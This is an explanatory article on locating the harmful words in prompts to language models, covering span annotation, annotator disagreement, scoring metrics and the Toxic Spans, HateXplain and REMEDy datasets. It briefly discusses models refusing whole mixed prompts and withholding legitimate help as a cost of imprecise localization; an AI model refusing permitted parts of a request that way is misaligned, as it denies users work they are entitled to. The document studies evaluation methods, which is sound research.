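# Reference labels and annotator disagreement in measuring how accurately systems locate the harmful part of a prompt

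## What it means to locate the harmful part of a prompt and to score the result

Harm localization is the task of identifying which words make a prompt harmful. A prompt is the message a user sends to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most safety classifiers label the whole prompt safe or unsafe. A localizer instead returns a span, which is a continuous stretch of text with a stated first and last character, word or token (a word or word fragment that a language model processes). Researchers score a localizer by comparing its spans with reference spans, also called gold labels or ground truth, which people, models or rules marked beforehand. The resulting accuracy figure depends on both the localizer and whoever or whatever marked the reference spans, and readers cannot tell from the figure alone how much each contributed.

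### Mixed prompts and partial answers

Localization matters most for mixed prompts, single messages that contain both a legitimate request and a harmful element. This 19-word message will serve as the example throughout:

> Translate my cover letter into French and tell me how to bypass the licence check on my translation software.

A model that refuses the whole message withholds a translation nobody objects to, but one that answers all of it explains how to get around copy protection.

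Several developers and researchers ask models for something between full help and refusal. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows them to help with a task "in full or in part" and asks them to be open about leaving something out. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes an instruction that tells a model to decline the unsafe part of a request and offer a safe alternative. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar expectation into the training of reasoning models. Its grading instructions define over-rejection as refusing a query with both safe and unsafe components instead of helping with the safe ones. An answer earns 0.2 points for each of five criteria, one of which is separating the safe parts of the request from the risky ones.

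A model can meet this expectation without anyone marking the harmful words in the prompt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with rewards that depend on the safety of the answer, not on a classification of the user's intent. But the location stays implicit, and an outsider can only infer which words the model treated as harmful by looking at what the answer omits.

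People can inspect an explicit span, and other software can act on it. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model, a separate classifier that screens text going into or out of a language model. Their guard ranks words by their effect on its unsafe score, masks the high-risk ones and fills the gaps with safer text. It turned "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" into a request about understanding the concept of the universe, which is safe but not what the user asked for. In a pipeline like this, the span's boundaries determine which text the guard replaces and which it keeps.

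There is also some evidence that verdicts on whole messages become less reliable when a harmful passage sits among harmless ones. When Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) blended harmful texts with longer harmless ones in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, the detection rates of four external safeguards fell by at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

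### Three judgments behind one span

Marking a span looks like a single act, but it rests on three judgments, and reasonable people can dispute each of them.

The first is whether the prompt is harmful at all. Anthropic says it would not want Claude to help someone violate intellectual property rights, and a licence check exists to protect such rights. But the user writes of "my" translation software and may have paid for it and lost the key, so annotators can't tell from the message alone. The annotation codebook in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, has a separate "ambiguous" class for requests that could reasonably be read as either benign or malicious. Without such a class, annotators have to choose one of the two readings.

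Small changes in wording can change this first judgment. Yuan and colleagues compared two prompts that asked for the same technical values for igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. One read like a calculation exercise, while the other opened by asking how to light a pyrogen at a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. The researchers call intent "relatively subjective" and report that their intent classifier leans conservative, labelling as malicious some prompts that are arguably dual-use (having both legitimate and harmful applications).

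The harmful idea in a prompt can be hard to identify, as an example in Anthropic's constitution shows. If a user asks how to whittle a knife, Claude should explain, but if the user asks how to whittle a knife "so that I can kill my sister", Claude should withhold the instructions. The closing clause makes the request harmful, but the opening words specify the information to withhold. An annotator who marks what makes the prompt harmful and an annotator who marks what the model should not answer could therefore choose spans with no words in common, and both would be correct.

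The harmful idea can also lie outside the request itself. Chu and colleagues used innocuous instructions, such as to translate or summarize a text, and put the harm in the accompanying text. The candidates for the harmful part are closer together in the licence prompt, where they are the act of bypassing the check and the request to be taught how.

The last judgment concerns which words carry the idea. Suppose that three annotators all consider the licence prompt harmful, and all because of the licence check:

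- Annotator A marks words 12 to 15, "bypass the licence check".
- Annotator B marks words 12 to 19, "bypass the licence check on my translation software".
- Annotator C marks words 8 to 19, everything from "tell me" onwards.

Each span has something in its favor. A marked the shortest phrase that names the act. B included the thing acted on, without which the act is incomplete. C marked the entire request that a model would have to decline, and C's span is the only one whose removal leaves a nearly grammatical sentence. A span also doesn't show why the annotator chose it. C may prefer longer spans, or may think the harm lies in asking for instructions, in which case C disagrees with A on the second judgment, not the third.

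Written instructions can settle some of this in advance, but projects differ in the rules they choose. Under the manual in *DANGERLENS* (2026), annotators saw a harmful prompt and one word, and decided whether the word itself denotes a concrete harmful concept. They were not to count harm that came only from the surrounding request, so "how" or "use" stays harmless even in a question about manufacturing drugs. These annotators scored single words rather than marking spans, but applied to the licence prompt, the same rule would exclude C's "tell me how to". *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of prompts with marked spans, uses the opposite rule, which is to mark the full expression according to its meaning in context.

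Instructions can also remove the first judgment from the annotator's task. In *CANS* (2026), a paper on steering language models through their neurons, a classifier first labeled each model response as toxic or not. The annotator had to accept that label and select one span, keeping nearby words needed to identify the target or preserve the meaning. Disagreement about these spans could concern only the second and third judgments, and any error in the classifier's label would carry over into the spans.

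### Scoring one span against another

Let P be the set of words that a system marked and R the set of words in the reference. The symbol ∩ stands for the words in both sets, ∪ for the words in either, and vertical bars for the number of words in a set. The four usual measures are then:

- Precision = |P ∩ R| / |P|, the share of the marked text that the reference also marks.
- Recall = |P ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the reference text that the system marked.
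- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.
- IoU (intersection over union) = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|, the shared text divided by the text that either span covers.

We can treat A's span as a system's output and B's as the reference. All four words the system marked are in the reference, so precision is 4/4, or 1.00. The system found four of the reference's eight words, so recall is 4/8, or 0.50. F1 is 0.67. The two spans together cover eight words and share four, so IoU is 4/8, or 0.50.

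For a single pair of spans, F1 and IoU carry the same information, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). F1 gives partly overlapping spans a higher score, so an F1 of 0.67 in one paper and an IoU of 0.50 in another may represent the same performance.

B's span was the reference only because the calculation needed one. Nothing in the wording of the prompt makes B right and A wrong. If A's span is the reference instead, B's span scores a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, so the same disagreement now counts as marking too much text rather than missing half of the harmful text.

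The choice of reference can change which of two systems scores higher. The table compares A's four-word span with the output of a system that marks all 19 words, which amounts to refusing the whole message.

| Reference | A's span: precision | A's span: recall | A's span: F1 | Whole prompt: precision | Whole prompt: recall | Whole prompt: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
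| Annotator B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Annotator C | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The four-word span scores higher when A or B is the reference, but the crude system scores much higher when C is, even though it would also withhold the cover letter. The effect is large because the prompt is short and C's span takes up most of it. In a message with several paragraphs of legitimate text, marking everything would score badly against any of the three.

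### What each kind of error costs

Low recall means that harmful text stays in the part of the prompt that the model answers, which can lead it to produce harmful output. Chu and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,357 harmful texts paired with nine harmless tasks. In the translation task, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the texts on average. Those texts were harmful throughout and averaged about 311 tokens, so the figure applies to cases where a system misses an entire harmful passage. It is a poor estimate of the danger of missing a few words at the edge of one.

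Recall does not distinguish between these situations because it weights every word equally. A system that marked only words 16 to 19, "on my translation software", would get the same scores against B's span as A's span does (precision 1.00, recall 0.50, F1 0.67, IoU 0.50). But deleting A's span removes the bypass and leaves a harmless fragment, whereas deleting words 16 to 19 leaves "tell me how to bypass the licence check" intact.

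Low precision, by contrast, can lead the system to withhold legitimate help. Anthropic's constitution states that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice, and it lists misidentifying a request as harmful based on superficial features as a failure to avoid. The effect on the user again depends on which words are wrongly marked. If B's span is the reference, a system that also marks "tell me how to" has lower precision, but the user is no worse off. If it also marks "Translate my cover letter into French", the user doesn't get the translation.

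F1 gives equal weight to missing harmful text and flagging safe text, so swapping the prediction and the reference doesn't change the score. Developers usually treat one error as worse than the other. In the scheme of Sun and colleagues, an answer that fails to separate the safe parts from the risky ones loses 0.2 points on that criterion, while an answer with harmful content scores zero regardless of its other merits. Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. Lek and colleagues expect accurate localization to remove the unsafe evidence "with minimal edits", which puts recall first and precision second. A localizer tuned for the highest F1 may therefore strike a balance between recall and precision that none of these groups would choose.

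### From instructions to a score

Every localization score depends on choices made at several steps. First, the instructions define what counts as harmful and how much surrounding text belongs in a span. Then people, models or rules produce the labels. When several annotators mark the same prompt, researchers can report inter-annotator agreement, often corrected for the matches that random labelling would produce.

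Researchers need an aggregation rule to combine the spans from A, B and C into one reference set, and the choice of rule can decide whose reading ends up in the reference. A scoring rule then compares the system's output with that reference. It may count characters, words or whole spans, and it may or may not give credit for partial overlap. Depending on the scoring rule, a system that marks A's four words can earn full credit, partial credit or none when the reference is B's eight words.

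## Toxic Spans and HateXplain: the social media datasets that set the method

Researchers worked out many of these choices on social media posts before applying them to prompts. The conventions come from two datasets from 2020 and 2021, Toxic Spans and HateXplain. Crowd workers highlight the offending words, a vote or an average merges their highlights, and a program scores systems against the merged highlights using F1 or IoU. Both datasets consist of comments that insult or threaten people, where the harm often lies in the words themselves. They don't contain requests to a language model like the licence prompt, which is harmful because of what the user asks for.

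### How raters marked toxic spans

Toxic Spans began as a competition in SemEval, a series of contests in which teams build systems for the same language task. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues organised the contest and describe it in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021). The comments came from Civil Comments, a start-up that moderated discussions for publications until 2017. Crowd raters had already scored them for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that can make people want to leave a conversation. The organisers sent new raters some of the roughly 30,000 comments that a majority had called toxic. The contest used 10,629 comments, including a test set of 2,000.

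The organisers told raters that a majority had already judged the comment toxic and asked them to highlight "the toxic word sequences (spans) of the comment". Raters decided how long each span should be. They also assigned each span to one of five categories, such as insult or threat, but this was mainly to get them thinking, and the organisers later merged the categories.

Raters who thought a comment was not toxic after all, or that all of it should be highlighted, were told, "check the appropriate box and do not highlight any span". Two opposite judgments therefore produced the same unmarked text. Each judgment had its own box, and the full data release records which one each rater ticked, according to *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions...* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier et al., 2022). The contest's reference spans lose this distinction because they list only the character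 positions that survived merging, and a comment with no such positions has an empty reference. A system that marked every word of such a comment would score zero on it, even if every rater had ticked the box for the whole comment. A prompt dataset with the same design would give a wholly harmful prompt the same reference as a harmless one.

The organisers planned for seven raters per comment, but some comments had as few as three in the test set and two in the training set. The 2022 paper mentions three raters per comment, but it also reports 59,486 judgements for 11,035 comments, or about 5.4 each, which fits the earlier account better.

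To measure agreement, the organisers treated each character as a separate decision, toxic or not, and computed Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The average was 0.61 on 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on larger samples of up to 1,000. They consider this reasonably high for such a subjective task.

These figures depend on which comments go into the sample. In a later check for the 2022 study, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 87 comments to five raters each. Earlier raters had judged all 87 toxic, but only 51 seemed toxic to most of the new raters and only 31 to all five. Average kappa was 0.48 on all 87, 0.55 on the 51 and 0.65 on the 31. So part of the disagreement about which words were toxic came from disagreement about whether the comments were toxic at all, even though the instructions presented that question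 as settled.

A character is toxic in the reference if more than half of the raters highlighted it, and each unbroken run of such characters becomes a span. For the licence prompt, all three annotators marked "bypass the licence check", B and C also marked "on my translation software", and only C marked "tell me how to", so this rule would return B's span.

### An all-or-nothing rule for empty references

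The organisers computed F1 over characters for each comment and then averaged over the test set. When the reference is empty, recall would require dividing by zero, so they needed an extra rule. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, write it as a formula. With P for the characters that the system marked and R for the reference, the score for one comment is:

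- F1(P, R) if R contains at least one character;
- 1 if both R and P are empty;
- 0 if R is empty and P is not.

A system that marks even one character in a comment with an empty reference therefore scores zero on that comment. Schouten and colleagues found that such comments made up 19.7% of the test set, so a program that never marked anything would have scored 19.7 out of 100, above the organisers' random baseline of 12.22.

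One team's error analysis suggests how much this rule lowered ordinary systems' scores. In *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu (2021) found 295 test comments in which their model marked text and the reference had none. Each of these scored zero, which lowered the model's overall score by 14.75 points. Its final score was 65.73, so these comments account for more than two fifths of the points it lost. Some of the 295 may be plain mistakes by the model, but the team considers the labelling of others subjective. The organisers' own examples of comments with empty references include "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", where many readers would have highlighted something.

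Few comments in the training data lacked a reference span. About 94% had at least one, against 80.3% of the test comments. Paraschiv and colleagues found an average toxicity score of 0.84 in both sets, so the difference probably arose from the span labelling, not from milder test comments. According to the organisers, many systems "seemed determined to tag some spans", and many teams reported very poor results on comments without reference spans. The organisers could not fully explain why such comments were so common, but suggested that merging the annotations may have been a cause.

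About 9% of comments in the contest data have empty references, compared with 48.7% in the full 2022 release, which covers largely the same comments. Both papers describe a majority vote over characters. They may differ in which raters counted towards the majority, but neither paper makes this clear. On the 2022 release, a program that marked nothing would score about 49, while the best model in that study scored 63.0.

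### A list of 119 words against the best system

*HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning system, which combined three models built on BERT, an early language model. The team also tested a much simpler program that used a list of 119 words. Each word on the list had appeared inside a toxic span in more than half of its occurrences in the training data, and the program marked these words as toxic wherever they appeared.

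| Method | Character F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Winning system | 70.83 |
| Median team | 67.58 |
| 119 words from the training spans | 64.98 |
| Existing list of 2,989 abusive words | 50.98 |
| Existing list of 551 abusive words | 33.07 |
| Marking nothing (calculated from the scoring rule) | 19.7 |
| Marking characters at random | 12.22 |

The winning system scored less than six points higher than a word list that ignores context. Its average precision was slightly lower than the list's (75.01 against 76.71), but its recall was higher (89.66 against 82.22). This suggests that for most of the test comments, knowing which words raters usually highlight is enough to reproduce the reference labels. The organisers report that most training spans are single words and that the most common, such as "stupid" and "idiot", occur hundreds of times. Longer spans depend more on context but are too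 few to affect the average much.

The short list also did better than the two much longer lists, which other researchers had compiled for different purposes, probably in part because it reflects these raters' habits. A system can score higher on this test by learning those habits as well as by recognising abuse.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues report 64.98 as the highest F1 among the thresholds they tried, which may slightly overstate the list's performance. In the 2022 study, a cruder list scored 41.0, against 63.0 for the best model. That list included every word that appeared in a toxic training span, which would cover harmless words such as the "of" in "piece of crap", and it was scored against many more empty references. But when Schouten and colleagues rebuilt the selective kind of list for the contest data, the gap was again small, with 59.8 for the list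 and 64.4 for BERT.

A good score on Toxic Spans is therefore weak evidence that a method could find the harmful part of a prompt. For example, a list of abusive words would miss "Bypass the licence check" because it contains none.

The differences among the leading teams were even smaller. The runner-up finished 0.06 points behind the winner, equivalent to about one test comment in 2,000 going from no credit to full credit. The winner's lead over the median team was equivalent to 65 such comments. Roughly 394 test comments had empty references, so a modest change in how the organisers merged the labels could have reordered much of the ranking.

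### Errors in the reference spans

Participating teams also found mistakes in the annotations, which the organisers group into three types. Some comments contain the same toxic expression more than once, but the reference marks only some of the occurrences. Other references omit toxic words or include harmless ones.

Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021), in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, give an example in which the reference span is "r one th", a fragment of "for one thing". The comment goes on to call people liars and thugs, but the reference marks neither word, so a system that found both insults would score zero. Salemi and colleagues say such cases are not extremely common. The winning team repaired partly labelled words before training its models.

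The labels for a word can also vary between comments. The contest's reference marks "stupid" in a remark that people "make stupid decisions", but the 2022 version marks nothing in "Or maybe we should place a tax on stupid ideas like yours", which is aimed more directly at another user. This is less clearly an error than "r one th", because raters could have had reasons to treat the two comments differently.

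### How HateXplain collected and merged its rationales

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab to study whether classifiers label posts for the same reasons as people. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. The majority decided the label. The researchers left out of their analysis the 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels.

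Annotators then highlighted the words that could justify the final label, known as the rationale, but only in posts that the majority had called hateful or offensive. They had to take the label as given, much like the annotators in *CANS*. HateXplain tried to return each post to the people who had classified it, but this was not always possible, so some annotators may have justified a label they had not chosen. Each post received rationales from two or three people, who highlighted about 5.5 tokens on average. The average post in the dataset has 23.4 tokens.

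To merge the rationales, Mathew and colleagues did not take a vote. They calculated the share of annotators who had marked each token and turned the shares into weights that add up to 1. If v_i is the share for token i, the standard formula for its weight is

w_i = exp(v_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_j / τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the post. The parameter τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the tokens that most annotators marked.

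The table shows how much of the total weight each part of the licence prompt would receive at two temperatures, if each word counts as one token.

| Words | Share of annotators | Total weight at τ = 1 | Total weight at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate my cover letter into French and" | 0 | 22% | 1% |
| "tell me how to" | 1/3 | 18% | 3% |
| "bypass the licence check" | 1 | 35% | 81% |
| "on my translation software" | 2/3 | 25% | 15% |

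At the higher temperature, the harmless part of the prompt receives more weight than "tell me how to" because it contains more words. At the lower temperature, the result is close to A's four-word span. HateXplain tuned the temperature on a validation set, so the merged rationale depends on that setting as well as on the annotators' choices.

These weights served as a training target. Scores such as F1 require a yes-or-no label for each token, and later work usually labels a token "yes" if a majority of annotators marked it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard setup, with a threshold of 0.5. If only two annotators highlighted a post, a token that only one of them marked falls exactly on that threshold.

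### What the agreement figure of 0.46 measures

Mathew and colleagues report an agreement of 0.46, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, but it can handle more than two annotators. The figure measures agreement on whether a post is hateful, offensive or normal, which three annotators judged for each post. The researchers compare it with agreement in earlier hate speech datasets.

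*Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) correctly cites 0.46 as agreement on the labels, and Schouten and colleagues point out that the original paper reports no inter-annotator agreement for the spans. *Learning to Explain* (2026) and *LIME-LLM* (2026) both mistakenly list 0.46 in a table of agreement on rationales, next to values of 0.84 and 0.64 for words marked in two other datasets. Both papers use the table to argue that their evaluation data are reliable.

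The mistake makes little numerical difference here, since Muscato and colleagues give an alpha of 0.42 for HateXplain's labels and 0.49 for its rationales. But agreement on labels is not a reliable guide to agreement on spans. In HateBRXplain, a similar dataset of Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, alpha is higher for labels (0.75) than for rationales (0.62).

The original paper's appendix contains one check on the rationales. The average IoU between two annotators' rationales was 0.54, compared with 0.36 when a program picked five tokens at random for each simulated annotator. The random figure is surprisingly high, since two random picks of five tokens from a 23-token post would have an expected IoU of only about 0.13. Very short posts may have raised the average, but without a breakdown by length it is hard to tell how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance.

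Some of the disagreement about labels matters less for localization. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo found that 42.6% of all annotator disagreement in HateXplain is over whether a post is hateful or offensive. Annotators highlight words in both kinds of post, so a system that only has to find the offending words can ignore that distinction. The remaining disagreement involves the label "normal" and matters more, because a post with that label has no rationale.

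Some of the majority labels also seem questionable. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose predictions differed from the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and considered 335 of the labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about identity groups. If they were right, at least 17% of the test labels are doubtful. But they reviewed only posts where the prediction and label differed, so their review cannot provide an error rate for the whole dataset.

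### Token F1 and IoU F1

HateXplain popularised two ways of scoring a model's rationale, both of which Mathew and colleagues took from ERASER, an earlier benchmark for explanations. Token F1 is the ordinary F1 computed over tokens instead of characters. IoU F1 is computed over whole spans, and a predicted span counts as correct if its IoU with any reference span is greater than 0.5.

Token F1 and IoU F1 can give very different results for the same output. Against B's span, A's span had a token F1 of 0.67 and an IoU of exactly 0.50. A match requires an IoU greater than 0.5, so the IoU F1 is 0. If A had also included the next word, "on", the IoU would be 5/8, or 0.63. Token F1 would rise to 0.77, and IoU F1 would rise from 0 to 1.

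The published results show the same contrast. BERT, with tokens chosen by its attention weights, had a token F1 of 0.497 and a span-level IoU F1 of 0.130. A smaller network trained on the human rationales had nearly the same token F1, 0.506, but a much higher IoU F1, 0.222. The token scores alone would not show that difference.

The low scores may come partly from how the rationales were extracted. HateXplain took each model's five highest-scoring tokens, about the average length of a human rationale. These tokens may not be adjacent, which makes it hard to match a span. The fixed number also limits token F1. If the annotators marked only two tokens, a model that returns five can reach a precision of at most 0.40 and an F1 of at most 0.57, however well it ranks the tokens.

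### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Schouten and colleagues tested how well methods carry over between the two datasets. They scored both with the Toxic Spans rule and, in one setting, told the system in advance which texts were toxic. BERT scored 74.9 on toxic HateXplain posts after training on HateXplain, but 42.7 after training on Toxic Spans. Its score on Toxic Spans fell from 64.4 to 25.7 when it was trained on HateXplain instead. Existing word lists, which need no training on either dataset, did better than models trained on the other dataset, with best scores of 47.4 on HateXplain and 46.1 on Toxic Spans.

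The two collections differ in both vocabulary and labelling, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. However, the researchers noticed that the language models often marked the target of an insult along with the insult itself, which the scoring counted as an error. HateXplain's annotators seem to have included targets fairly often, since "white" is among the three most frequent content words in their rationales for offensive posts. A and B's disagreement over "on my translation software" is also about whether the target belongs in the span. A model that learns one dataset's convention for targets can lose precision on the other without being any worse at recognising abuse.

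## REMEDy: harmful spans marked in prompts to language models

REMEDy applies the highlighting method to prompts for language models. Piano and colleagues published it in August 2026 to train moderation systems that can identify the words behind a decision to block a prompt. Its 6,011 prompts include requests for dangerous help as well as insults, and annotators also marked words that only look dangerous. One published example is a request for methods to "bypass valid software licensing", which is close to the harmful half of the licence prompt.

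### Whole expressions and nested spans

Each span has one of 21 labels. Fourteen name a kind of malicious content, such as "crime act", "illicit drug" or "digital crime and violation". Six name the target of the act, such as a living being, an organisation or a location. The last label, "harmless", is for words that look dangerous but are innocent in context, like "kill the lights".

Under the rule to mark full expressions, annotators who see "Explain how to steal from a church" should mark "steal from a church" as a crime act, not just "steal". They should then mark "church" inside that span as the target.

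In the licence prompt, this rule would exclude C's "tell me how to", because the published examples leave out the words that ask for instructions. The rule seems to favour B's span over A's, since other reference spans in the dataset include the place, time or business setting of an act. But A could reply that "bypass the licence check" is already an entire expression, and the rules contain no test for where an expression ends. The choice of target is also open, so one annotator might mark "the licence check" and another "my translation software".

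Nesting affects the scores because Piano and colleagues count spans, not words. Suppose the reference consists of B's span and, nested inside it, "my translation software". A system that returns only B's span has marked every word in the reference. But B's span has an IoU of only 3/8 with the nested span, which is too low for a match, so the system has found one of two reference spans and its recall is 0.50.

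### Prompt labels inherited from older datasets

Piano and colleagues sampled 5,287 prompts from existing collections and automatically gave each an overall label based on its source. They labelled prompts "malicious" if they came from collections of unsafe requests, "doubtful" if they came from XSTest or part of OR-Bench (two collections of harmless questions that models tend to refuse), and "benign" if they were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

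The overall label determines which spans an annotator can mark. Malicious prompts receive malicious and target spans, doubtful prompts receive only harmless spans, and benign prompts receive none. As in *CANS*, an error in the overall label carries over into the spans. If a source wrongly lists a harmful prompt as benign, the prompt has no reference spans, and a system that finds the harmful words loses precision.

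Piano and colleagues list ToxicChat and AEGIS as sources of unsafe prompts, but both also contain safe ones, and 1,067 of the prompts taken from them count as safe. They do not say whether these prompts are doubtful or benign, which would determine whether annotators looked for harmless spans in them.

Labels from different collections may also mean different things. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes a pool of prompts in which "malicious" meant a harmful instruction in one source and a prompt injection (an attempt to override a model's instructions) in two others. REMEDy's sources have more similar purposes, but they also come from separate projects with their own definitions of unsafe text.

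*Paved with True Intents* (2026) provides some evidence of how often such labels change when prompts are labelled again. Annotators relabelled prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, and 27.5% of them changed from safe to harmful or the reverse. The rate for typical prompts is probably much lower, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. The new labels are also open to dispute, as the annotators' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.55. None of REMEDy's prompts came from WildGuardMix, so the figure only suggests that labels for borderline prompts may be unreliable, and REMEDy includes many such prompts by design.

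REMEDy also has no label for the legitimate part of a mixed prompt. In the licence prompt, "Translate my cover letter into French" would stay unmarked, because under the rules annotators mark harmless spans only in doubtful prompts, which have no malicious content. Piano and colleagues do not report how many of their prompts are mixed, and both malicious prompts in their table of examples contain a single request. A system could earn a high score mostly on prompts that are harmful throughout, which contain little legitimate text to mark by mistake.

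### Model proposals and human corrections

Annotators marked the first 1,000 prompts entirely by hand. This phase trained the annotators and let the researchers revise the rules, but the paper does not mention anyone rechecking prompts marked under earlier versions. For the remaining prompts, a language model given the rules as instructions proposed spans. A program discarded any proposal that did not occur in the prompt or had an unknown label, and annotators reviewed the rest. Up to 4,287 prompts, or 71% of the dataset, went through this second process. The number with proposed spans is lower, since benign prompts have none.

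Reviewing a proposed span is a different task from marking a prompt from scratch. Suppose the model proposes A's span for the licence prompt. An annotator who would have chosen B's span may accept A's, because it isn't clearly wrong and accepting it is easier than redrawing the boundary. The reference then contains a span that the annotator approved but would not have drawn. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting value anchoring. It can also inflate agreement, because two reviewers who see the same proposal may both accept it when they would have marked different spans on their own.

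Anchoring may have affected what the reference leaves out as well as where its spans end. Piano and colleagues report that the reviewers corrected wrong labels and removed redundant or spurious spans, but do not mention reviewers adding spans that the model had missed or moving boundaries. If reviewers rarely did either, the reference still omits harmful text that the model missed, and a better system would lose precision by marking it.

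Nobody has measured anchoring in REMEDy, but experiments on other tasks suggest that it is a risk. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers anchored on a language model's suggestions when labelling deliberately ambiguous material. The study did not test experts, and practising on 1,000 prompts may have made REMEDy's annotators more willing to overrule the model.

Reviewers also seem to correct less when correcting takes more effort. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) checked an AI system's annotations of tables of emissions data, a task with objectively right answers. Those who had to correct every error they flagged made fewer corrections and missed more errors than those who didn't. They also changed fewer entries that were already right, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Deciding where a span ends is less objective, so REMEDy's reviewers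 had more room to accept a proposal they would not have made themselves.

Model output can also improve the labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from what they write, annotators saw the model's answers only after giving their own. The model's answers revealed some examples that people had overlooked, and the researchers kept a record of each independent judgment. Following a similar procedure for even a few hundred of REMEDy's prompts would have shown how much the proposals changed people's spans.

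The remaining 724 prompts, about 12% of the dataset, are paraphrases written by the language model Qwen3-235B to add examples to rare categories. The model replaced each marked span with an equivalent expression and kept the number, labels and nesting of the spans unchanged. A paraphrase therefore repeats the labelling decision of its source prompt. Paraphrases make up 19% of the unsafe prompts, and most examples of copyright violation and drug trafficking are synthetic.

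Piano and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand and compared numerical representations of the original and synthetic spans, finding an average similarity of 0.88. These checks test whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of its source but do not verify the original span boundaries.

The paraphrases may also have made the test easier for models trained on REMEDy. The researchers split the dataset into 5,111 training prompts and 900 test prompts in three different ways and averaged the results. They balanced the splits by category but do not mention keeping each paraphrase in the same set as its source. If some pairs were separated, the models were trained on near copies of test prompts.

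### No agreement figure for the reference spans

The paper reports no inter-annotator agreement for the reference spans and does not say how many people marked or reviewed each prompt. Readers therefore can't tell what F1 a careful second annotator would get against the reference, which makes it hard to judge how much a system with an F1 of 0.84 could still improve.

The paper reports three agreement percentages, but they are for ratings of a model's output. Seven people rated the spans that a trained model, Gemma2-9b, had produced for 100 malicious prompts. They judged whether the spans justified the verdict (faithfulness), whether any were incorrect or irrelevant (spurious rationales), and whether they were clear without the full prompt (comprehensibility). Each percentage is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same score, averaged over all pairs of raters and not corrected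 for chance.

The mean scores can be used to estimate how much of this agreement could be due to chance. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming that raters gave whole-number scores.

| Rating | Mean score | Observed agreement | Chance agreement, at least | Chance-corrected agreement, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (1 to 3) | 2.89 | 85.7% | 80% | 0.27 |
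| Spurious rationales (0 to 2, lower is better) | 0.28 | 69.6% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Comprehensibility (1 to 3) | 2.94 | 90.8% | 89% | 0.18 |

For example, the mean comprehensibility rating is 2.94 on a scale that ends at 3, so at least 94% of the ratings must be 3. Two ratings drawn at random would then match at least 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 of the time. The raters matched 0.908 of the time, so their agreement corrected for chance is at most (0.908 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.18.

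Piano and colleagues note that all three percentages exceed 60%, which they describe as a commonly accepted threshold for subjective annotation. But chance alone would reach or nearly reach that threshold on every scale. The raters may have been careful, but because almost every set of spans got top marks, the ratings cannot show whether they would have noticed bad ones.

The raters also scored existing spans rather than marking their own. A rater could reasonably give full marks to both A's and B's spans for the licence prompt, so even perfect agreement on these scales would not establish which boundaries to use.

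### Strict and relaxed evaluation

The main results use HateXplain's matching rule, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. The span detection score ignores the span's label. Piano and colleagues fine-tuned several existing models on REMEDy's prompts and spans and compared them with larger general-purpose models that received only instructions and a few examples.

| Model | Training on REMEDy | Detection F1, strict | Detection F1, relaxed |
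|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | Yes | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Llama3.1-8b | Yes | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| NuNER-Zero | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.63 | 0.79 |

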